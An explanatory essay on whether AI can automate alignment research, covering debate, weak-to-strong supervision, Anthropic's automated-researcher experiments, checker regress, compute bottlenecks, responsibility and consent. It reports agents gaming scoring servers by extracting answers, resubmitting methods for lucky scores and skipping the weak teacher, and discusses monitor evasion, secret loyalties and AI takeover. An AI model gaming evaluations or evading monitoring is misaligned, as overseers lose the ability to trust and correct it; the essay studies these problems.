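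In **debate**, one system argues that the result is genuine and another argues that it isn't. The judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, knows less than either. Each side attacks the other's claims until they disagree about something the judge can settle, such as whether a particular question appears in both files. Debate assumes that lies are harder to defend than to expose. If a misleading argument takes one sentence and its refutation takes days of mathematics, the wrong side may win.

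**Task decomposition** breaks the question into parts that a person can check. For example, the person might check whether test questions leaked into the training data, whether the scoring program counts lies correctly, whether the old and new methods got the same amount of computing power, and whether the difference between their results is larger than chance would produce. If a part is still too hard, the person can divide it again or use an AI assistant that has proved reliable on easier questions. The method assumes that someone can divide the problem without leaving out anything important, and that sound answers to the parts add up to a sound conclusion.

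Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that existing methods can handle this adding up. Their paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" research tasks, whose results experts can verify, from "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. People's judgement is systematically wrong on others, and Bowkis and colleagues think these include weighing the evidence that a powerful model is safe.

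Pieces of evidence may share a weakness. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it only one time in 100,000. But if they all fail whenever the model detects that it is being tested, all five will miss it one time in ten, and the last four tests add nothing. A person could check each test, find nothing wrong with it and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

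### Weak-to-strong supervision

Researchers can't yet study how people supervise an AI that far surpasses them, so they study weak-to-strong supervision instead. They train a capable model on the answers of a small, weaker model, which stands in for the person. Many of those answers are wrong, and the researchers hope the stronger model will learn the intended task without copying the mistakes.

The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

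share recovered = (result − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the supervisor's answers, the share of the gap recovered is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.75. The share is 0 if the strong model only matches the supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than the supervisor.

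Researchers need the correct answers to calculate the ceiling, so they can measure progress only on questions that people already know how to mark. They have to hope that a method that works on those questions will also work where nobody knows the answers.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic gave this problem to AI agents, in the experiment where people only set the direction. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better, and the strong model had about eight times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the weak one. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, starting from the researchers' code, then recovered 97% after five days and 800 cumulative hours of work, at a cost of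 about $18,000. In the example above, recovering 97% of the gap would raise the strong model's score from 64.6% to 79.4%.

The 97% figure probably overstates how well the agents did. They could submit answers to the scoring server without limit and keep the best result, so Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of the development process. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others changed a single answer and inferred the correct one from whether the score rose. On a coding task, agents skipped the weak teacher and simply ran the programs they were supposed to assess. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but none of them had predicted these tricks, and limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight.

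The agents' methods also didn't transfer reliably. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on coding, which was still twice as much as the human-tuned methods recovered. Another worked on mathematics but made coding worse. When the team applied one of the agents' ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report says it had recovered 78% of the gap, so the top-scoring method may never have been tested this way.

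Anthropic stresses that the problem it chose is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. Besides choosing the problem and the scoring, people pointed each agent in a different, deliberately vague direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress.

An Anthropic study from August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), addressed some of these weaknesses. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. The ten included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents at a time worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent surveyed the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received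 a score on three to five benchmarks. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one, depending on the failure. These scores are not comparable with the April figure, which was measured against the strong model's own best performance rather than a perfect result. The leading method for every failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

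The agents also outscored 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. On deception, Anthropic's summary reports 85% for Claude and 20% for people. But the 20% is the average for six people's proposals, while Claude made many attempts in each of several runs and the 85% averages only the best from each run. Anthropic says that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also couldn't revise their proposals after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

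Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no detectable difference to their results. If that holds up, people may contribute more by deciding how to measure success than by suggesting methods. Anthropic had similarly suggested in April that evaluation could replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

One test in the August study was closer to the situation the optimists have in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to fix all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same kind of audit that produced the final score. It was also only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8,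 scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Who checks the checker?

An AI checker is itself a model that somebody has to trust. If a second AI checks the first, somebody has to trust the second, and so on. Bowkis and colleagues describe how this regress would run through successive generations of AI. People establish that Agent 0 is safe. Agent 0 helps produce the evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people do a smaller share of the work each time. An early mistake could undermine every later assessment. If each assessment had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row were right would be about 60%.

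This can go wrong even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. When people reward research that looks right to them, training removes only the errors they notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

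Human scientists make undetected errors too. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, and they gave up the idea only after new experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this kind of correction, because a developer that wrongly concludes a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake, with catastrophic results.

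One reply is that the chain of checkers can start with one that people are able to verify. If each model is only slightly more capable than the one that assesses it, the assessor may be capable enough, as Sonnet 5 nearly was with Opus 4.8. People can also test each new checker by planting faults in a piece of work and counting how many it finds, or by having one model play a saboteur and seeing whether another catches it. Such tests can show that a checker is good at finding the faults people planted. They are less informative about faults that people would not have thought of, and the share of these may grow as the research gets harder to follow.

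Another reply is to use several independent checkers, so that one catches what another misses. Independence is hard to achieve, since models that share training data, methods or weights (their learned parameters) are likely to miss the same problems. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and monitored it for cheating. The monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The true rate could be higher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring. Checkers from a rival company would be more independent. OpenAI's dissent reports and outside auditors bring in people, whose mistakes are less likely to match a model's.

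Developers can also hide the tests from the system they are testing. In Anthropic's April experiment, the agents could query the scorer without limit, and some extracted the answers. In its August experiment, the operating system blocked the agents from reaching the hidden benchmark, and they had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers. But a hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose which methods to test further, so they needed a separate audit to judge those methods.

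Hiding a test doesn't help with a failure that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main problems for automated alignment, because agents have nothing to optimise against when no benchmark exists. They suggest training a model on the history of earlier AI systems to predict how the next one will go wrong. People could check the model's predictions about past systems against the record, but they would have to decide how far to trust its predictions about a new system before they knew whether those were right.

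## The view that AI research will go on needing people

Both views described so far allow that AI may come to do nearly all AI research. Other researchers doubt this and expect the work to go on needing people. They give three reasons. More training may not teach AI to choose what to research or to know which results to trust. Experiments take computing power and time, however clever the researcher is. And organisations are slow to adopt new systems and even slower to trust them. Not all of these reasons imply that people will be needed. A shortage of chips, for example, would slow AI research without giving people a role in it.

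### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" even though both transformed society. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They reject the view that AI is something like a separate species, and expect much human work to shift to controlling AI systems.

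The prediction is based on how earlier technologies spread. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products on them, early users learn to work with the products, and organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. The last stage takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, but it didn't work. It took them 40 years to learn to make use of being able to send electric power anywhere in a building, which meant reorganising the factory floor around the assembly line and changing how they hired and trained workers.

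Unreliability is one reason for delay. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company can give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten at any task, so somebody has to watch it. Narayanan's team at Princeton measured accuracy and reliability separately in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and working without a person.

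These delays matter least inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic's staff use its models before the public can, and they went from writing nearly all of their code to less than a fifth of it in little more than a year. Slow adoption elsewhere still affects these companies because they need money from customers and investors to pay for chips. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such bottlenecks structural, and argues that they won't disappear just because companies develop models faster. But a shortage of money would slow AI research whether people or AI systems were doing it.

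Narayanan has become a little more cautious about the limits of the framework. In remarks quoted by O'Reilly, he said that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would be no exception to the slow spread of technology. In the keynote, he said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement might cause. He still isn't very worried about it. He argues that people conflate four things: AI that builds its successor, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. None implies any of the others. An AI system that had built its own successor would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years, before it could cure a disease.

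Narayanan expects people's work to move from building AI to evaluating it. The people who rowed a boat also decided where it went. Engines took over the rowing, and large ships now employ dozens of specialists to decide where to go and how to get there. Likewise, people would do less of the AI research but keep direction-setting and oversight. Narayanan doesn't think this will happen by itself, so his forecast depends partly on people choosing to stay in control. He warns researchers against using agents as black boxes, and says that automating peer review would give AI control over the direction of research.

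### Whether judgement comes from more training

Narayanan expects evaluation to be hard to automate because AI is much better at tasks whose results someone can verify. A program's speed is easy to measure, so developers can train a model to make programs faster. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a research question was worth asking. Creativity is even harder to score, because researchers don't understand it well enough in people to design a clear test. Narayanan suggests people build their ideas from a small number of reusable parts and improve their mental picture of a problem while working on it, which would explain why sleeping on a problem helps. He says today's systems can't do this, but he calls these explanations hypotheses.

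Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, makes the argument more bluntly. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, he wrote that general intelligence will require new ideas as well as better code, and that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control. The second claim is too strong, because Anthropic's June essay also covered the April experiment, in which people did little more than set the direction.

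Anthropic had anticipated the objection about judgement, and concedes that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose good problems. But it argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude is already good at. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's frontier models, arrive years apart. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, researchers who spend their time choosing them can each direct far more work than before. Anthropic also thinks that judgement may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes, and its early measurements of research judgement give some support to this.

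This is a better answer to the claim that progress will be slow than to the claim that it will need people. If the field depends on a human idea every few years, it still depends on people, though perhaps on very few of them. Incremental gains can also run out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these already reach half the maximum possible efficiency, optimisation can at most double it. The nine economists think AI might improve quickly at such well-defined tasks while remaining less effective at major breakthroughs. They add that this could change, because a system that was only good at optimising for benchmarks might come across a much better way for models to learn.

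### The bottleneck formula

Anthropic's claim that people can direct far more work raises the question of how much faster research becomes when AI does most of it but not all. Computer engineers use a formula for this called Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes one unit of time when people do everything. AI then takes over a share f of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does that share s times faster. AI's part now takes f/s, while the people's part still takes 1 − f. The project as a whole therefore goes faster by a factor of:

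1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 80% of a 100-day project 50 times faster than people would, its share falls from 80 days to 1.6. People still need 20 days for the rest, so the project takes 21.6 days and goes about 4.6 times faster. If AI does 95% of the work at the same speed, its share takes 1.9 days and the people's takes 5, for a total of 6.9 days, or about 14.5 times faster. Even if the AI took no time at all, the people's work would limit the speedup to 5 times in the first case and 20 times in the second.

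This helps explain why coding agents can transform an engineer's day but have much less effect on the company's output. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing it, maintaining it and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. Even if coding took no time, the whole job would go only 1.5 times faster.

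The same arithmetic shows why a company might want to remove the remaining people. The table continues the 100-day project example and adds a case in which people have only one day of work left.

| Days of human work left | Length of the project | Speed-up | Time saved by giving AI one more of those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.6 days | 4.6 times | 4.5% |
| 5 | 6.9 days | 14.5 times | 14% |
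| 1 | 3.0 days | 34 times | 33% |

When people do 20 days of the work, giving one of those days to AI makes little difference. When they do only one, giving it to AI shortens the project by a third and raises the speed-up from 34 times to 50 times. The less work people do, the more a company gains by giving another day of it to AI. The people who do the last day's work are extremely valuable if AI can't do it, but their jobs are the most obvious ones to cut if AI can, or if the company believes it can. The formula therefore supports the pessimists' claim about competition as much as it supports the view that people will still be needed.

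This argument also assumes that the steps follow one another and that the amount of work is fixed. But a person can review one project while AI works on several others, and AI makes some work worth doing that wasn't before. For example, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The share that AI can't speed up also doesn't have to be human work, since some of it is waiting for experiments to finish.

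### Compute and experiment time

The 20 million artificial researchers that Chan, Winter and colleagues imagined at OpenAI would also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its products. If testing an idea occupies a thousand chips for a week, the test will still take a week even if the idea comes 50 times faster.

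Better thinking might reduce the number of experiments a company needs. An automated researcher could choose its tests more carefully, or learn more from small ones. Nobody knows how far this could go. One attempt to estimate it from data on AI companies was inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say that experts disagree wildly about how much a million superb AI researchers would speed up progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose testing this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress, but note that this would be expensive.

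Some better methods may also work only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms help only as long as a company has enough compute to exploit them. If the company stopped adding chips, its models would eventually stop improving, whatever its automated researchers discovered.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* sets out both sides of the dispute. Sceptics say a tenfold increase in compute might take a model from 90% to 99% reliability, and the next only from 99% to 99.9%. Their opponents reply that companies don't have to rely on more chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says better methods already let a company get about four times as much from the same compute each year.

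Adding researchers may also bring diminishing returns. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that the more agents a company uses on a problem, the more they will repeat one another, so progress will look more linear than exponential. Anthropic's April experiment partly supports this, since its agents soon settled on similar ideas unless people pointed them in different directions.

Scarce compute makes the choice of experiments more important, but that is a reason to keep people involved only while they choose better than AI does. It also means that human review causes relatively little delay, since a day's review adds only about 1% to a three-month training run. The pressure to remove people is strongest where AI can finish the work in minutes and then has to wait for them.

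### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. This loop needn't sustain itself, because each improvement also makes the next one harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the two effects with a single number, much like the reproduction number of a disease. The loop sustains itself when this number is above 1. If a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 5% in the next round of research, then 2.5%, and so on, the number is 0.5 and the improvements add up to about 20% before they fade. If the first 10% instead leads to a further 12%, and that to 14.4%, the number is 1.2 and each round brings a larger improvement than the last.

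Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, for example if companies keep buying more chips. A company could also pass 1 before anyone noticed progress speeding up. The threshold is also different from the point at which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues show that even if AI did all of it, Good's intelligence explosion could fizzle out if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. And a loop could sustain itself with a fixed number of people still in it.

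Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close AI is to this threshold. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. It has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips that companies put into research, so the first factor is taken to be 1. The third is about 6.5, because a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency has added about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in past models. The second factor would then have to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

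The paper can offer only a rough check of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is 9% per point, which gives a product of about 0.6. The paper concludes that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

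The estimate of 9% per point could be too high or too low. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the staff were describing a different model, Mythos Preview. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect has probably grown. If the last eight points had brought the entire fourfold gain, each would have been worth about 19%, well above the threshold. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models grew 100-fold in six months, which also suggests that AI has recently become much more useful for research.

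The calculation also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips and could strengthen the loop. But local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose". They say the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

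By contrast, Chan, Winter and colleagues found that each doubling of AI's quality would take less time than the last. But they described what would happen once AI did all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop when people still do part of it. Both could be right if the loop is too weak to sustain itself now but becomes strong enough as AI takes over the rest of the work.

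### Ramez Naam's critique and the evidence since

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam, a futurist and novelist, is usually optimistic about technology and still expects AI to improve very rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues' main figures imply that the loop would have to be less than twice as strong. Much of the difference could come from assumptions about how much AI helps researchers. If Cunningham and colleagues' method used the gains from METR's survey, the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

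Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short stretches of research. Each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and further acceleration would need exponentially more compute and money. He also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think it has accelerated, but they find that each step has cost more than the one before and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

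METR's November assessment of Anthropic has weakened the claim that nothing was accelerating. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up that began in late 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. The assessment relied on Anthropic's own index of AI capability instead of the public one, but it has persuaded some forecasters. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has shortened its timelines, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Zvi himself thinks that some people are overreacting. Even if Naam is wrong about the acceleration, he could still be right that the loop can't yet sustain itself, because research speed can double while the reproduction number stays below 1.

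Naam argues that, on current evidence, fully autonomous self-improvement would not lead to a runaway explosion. Even if he is entirely right, AI could still replace every human researcher, though at a slower pace that gave people longer to prepare. Whether the research goes on needing people depends much more on whether some part of the work remains something AI can't do.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that any part of AI research will go on needing people. According to Noahpinion, he compares the field to mathematics, where he says models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 are now solving famous open problems. He argues that in both fields, persistence can turn up many results that people have missed. Narayanan's distinction suggests a limit to the comparison. A computer can check a formal proof, but an AI research team may need weeks of computing to find out whether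 a new training method works, and it has no test for whether it chose the right problem.

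## Whether people ought to keep their place: responsibility, consent and the case for handing over

Even if AI could do every part of AI research, people would still have to decide whether to let it. Many think people should keep a role in the research, because somebody has to answer for the results and everyone will have to live with them. Others would hand the research over to AI, and perhaps control of the future as well.

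### Who is to blame for a flaw that nobody chose

Suppose an AI agent is improving the training data for a company's next model. It writes a filter, tests it on a small model, finds gains on five benchmarks, and sends a researcher 2,000 lines of code with a one-page summary. She reads the summary and approves the change. But the filter also deletes most examples in which an assistant says it doesn't know something. The next model therefore makes up answers more often, and a few weeks after its release a nurse gives a patient a dose the model made up.

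Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that traditional ideas of responsibility fail in cases like this. He holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the result if the machine does what its operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

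A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, because it built a sound learning program and could not have predicted the delay.

He traced this loss of control through successive programming methods. Programmers who write every line can find and fix every error, but those who train a neural network can only test its behaviour from outside. In genetic programming, a computer produces programs by variation and selection, and the programmer has made "a machine that programs itself". An AI agent that writes the training code for its successor fits that description better than the lifts and robot pets of 2004.

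In the example, the researcher didn't know what the filter deleted, and the people who built the agent didn't choose the filter. On Matthias's reasoning, it might be unjust to blame any of them. Society would have to bear the cost, as it does through insurance and taxes when an accident is nobody's fault. He didn't think giving up learning machines was realistic.

But the researcher did know that she hadn't read the code, which is relevant. Matthias's argument is also weaker for AI research than for some of his own examples, such as a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. He points out that nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every diagnosis. An AI company does employ experts, and if they have no time to check an experiment, that is usually because the company chose to run more than they could check. His argument would be much stronger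 if the research became too hard for any expert to follow.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) worked out what it would take to keep somebody responsible, writing mainly about weapons that select their own targets. They argue that a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but not in control. They propose two conditions, and a system has to meet both.

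One condition, which they call **tracking**, is that the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. The test is whether it would behave differently if those facts or reasons were different. They describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

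The agent in the example fails in the same way. The company wants an honest model, but the agent measured only five benchmarks, so it would have recommended the filter whatever the effect on honesty. An honesty test would fix this problem, but it wouldn't catch other effects that nobody thought to measure. The company could also restrict its agents to changes whose effects it knows how to test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes if they can't safely share the road with cyclists.

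The other condition is **tracing**. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, how it could affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. That person may have acted long before the harm occurred. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for it because he chose to drink before driving.

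Applied to the flawed model, the condition gives different answers depending on how the flaw got through:

| What happened | Who meets the tracing condition |
|---|---|
| The researcher had time to read the code but skipped it | The researcher |
| Her manager gave her 200 changes a day to approve, knowing that she could read 30 | The manager, and perhaps the researcher if she never objected |
| The agent's builders knew it ignored effects it hadn't measured but thought checking was her job, while she thought the agent had checked | Nobody |
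| Nobody at the company could have understood the change | Nobody, unless the executives who authorised such research knew this beforehand |

Executives who knowingly start research that nobody can follow are responsible for what it leads to, as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. But an ordinary misunderstanding about whose job it was to check can leave nobody at a company responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

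On their account, one person who understands the system could be enough for meaningful control, even if AI does all the research. The account therefore supports oversight, but it supports participation only if people need to do some of the work to keep understanding it. Meaningful control also does not guarantee a good result, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon to commit a war crime is in control of it.

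A company could also make sure somebody takes the blame without giving anybody control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A researcher who signs approvals all day would be an example. Her signature might satisfy a lawyer, but the tracing condition requires that she was in a position to understand what she signed.

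### Why journals refuse AI authors

Scientific journals have already decided whether an AI system can be held responsible for research. After several papers listed ChatGPT as an author, *Nature* and *Science* ruled this out in January 2023. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, requires authors to contribute substantially, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. An AI system can plausibly do the research and the writing, but the committee excludes chatbots because they can't be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the result.

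Authors have to explain their work when somebody challenges it and correct it if it is wrong. If they were careless or dishonest, they may lose their reputation or their job. A model can also explain its work, possibly better than a human author could, but it has no career to lose, and its developer may have retired it by the time anyone finds the error.

Human authors don't always understand all of their own papers. A 2015 measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have explained every part of it. But the physicists had divided the work, so somebody could explain each part. If AI does a part that nobody checks, the person who signs the paper is promising to answer for work she can't vouch for. She can either learn enough to answer for the result or publish it with a clear statement that nobody vouches for that part. Current authorship rules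 leave little room for the second option, which could become a problem if AI produces important results faster than people can study them.

Much of the research inside frontier companies is never submitted to a journal, so no editor would have asked who could explain the filter in the example. The law might still provide a remedy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of liability require only simple causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. A court could therefore order the company to compensate the patient without finding anyone who had understood the filter. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to check their work, but compensation is a poor remedy for harm that is irreversible or affects everyone.

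### Consent and concentrated power

A company might understand its automated research perfectly and still have no right to take the risk on other people's behalf. Even a surgeon who is certain that an operation will help needs the patient's permission. By the same reasoning, a few companies should not decide alone on a process that could change everyone's safety and livelihood, however confident they are that it will go well.

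Eight billion people can't each have a veto, so the realistic version of this argument calls for authorisation by governments that voters can replace. Nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet, but people had decades to accept, refuse or regulate them as they spread. People wouldn't get that chance if automated AI research led to a rapid and irreversible loss of control. The consent argument is therefore much stronger if such an outcome is likely than if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

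The campaign behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that 80% of American voters in its poll preferred a vision of AI in which "humans stay in charge", while 10% preferred fast progress with light regulation. But the first vision also included strong privacy rights, protection for children and holding companies responsible for the harm they do. The poll therefore doesn't show how many voters care about human control in itself, and it is even weaker evidence of whether they want human researchers.

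Automation could leave fewer people making the decisions, as Chan and colleagues warned. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how this could end in a seizure of power. People who want to take over a country have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help, but AI could do that work instead. The paper's concerns are AI systems that openly obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups that keep the most powerful systems to themselves. Secret loyalties are a particular danger in automated research, because a model that helps build its successor might pass its loyalty on, and fewer human researchers would be around to notice.

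Central control has advantages. Inspectors could watch one project more closely than ten, and a project without rivals could afford to stop when something went wrong. But these advantages depend on the inspectors being independent and able to enforce a stop. A government might struggle to discipline a company that had become far more capable than everyone else, and if the government ran the project itself, the public would need some way to restrain both the government and the project. If there is only one project, someone other than the people running it should also be able to stop it.

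Keeping thousands of researchers employed would not give the public a say, since nobody elected them. Their freedom to resign or speak out is a useful check, but it falls far short of public consent. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments may have to decide whether to mandate a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. They also recommend that companies confidentially report how much they use AI in high-stakes decisions. The reporting proposal is more relevant to the consent argument, because a company could meet a quota of human researchers while leaving its most important decisions to AI.

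### What made restraint workable at Asilomar

Scientists have sometimes stopped their own work because of its risks to others. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create dangerous bacteria. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Some experiments would use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that built on the agreement.

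Several conditions made this possible. The scientists could specify exactly which experiments to pause and knew what they needed to work out before resuming. The pause lasted only months. Most researchers worked at public institutions and relied on public money, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. There was also little commercial pressure to continue, as the biotechnology company Genentech did not yet exist. Berg wrote in 2008 that a similar agreement would be harder to reach once many scientists worked for private companies.

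Asilomar is a less encouraging example of consent, because the scientists settled most of the questions among themselves. But in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research there while a panel of residents heard the evidence. The panel recommended letting it go ahead with additional safeguards. The residents needed several months to reach a reasonable decision, but they didn't need to become molecular biologists.

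Restraint was more contentious in research that makes pathogens more dangerous. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. The US government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses from 2014 to 2017, when it introduced a new review process. Scientists disagreed about which experiments were too dangerous and whether their benefits justified the risk, but the government could still impose a pause because it paid for much of the work.

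AI research shares a few of these conditions. Only a handful of companies can train frontier models, and they need data centres that are hard to hide. But private investors supply most of the money, and a company that pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't. It is also hard to identify the experiment that everyone should stop. An agent that fixes a bug in training code might be doing routine maintenance or taking one of the last steps towards a self-improving system. And OpenAI had believed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were isolated, so developers can't yet rely on containment as biologists rely on a secure laboratory.

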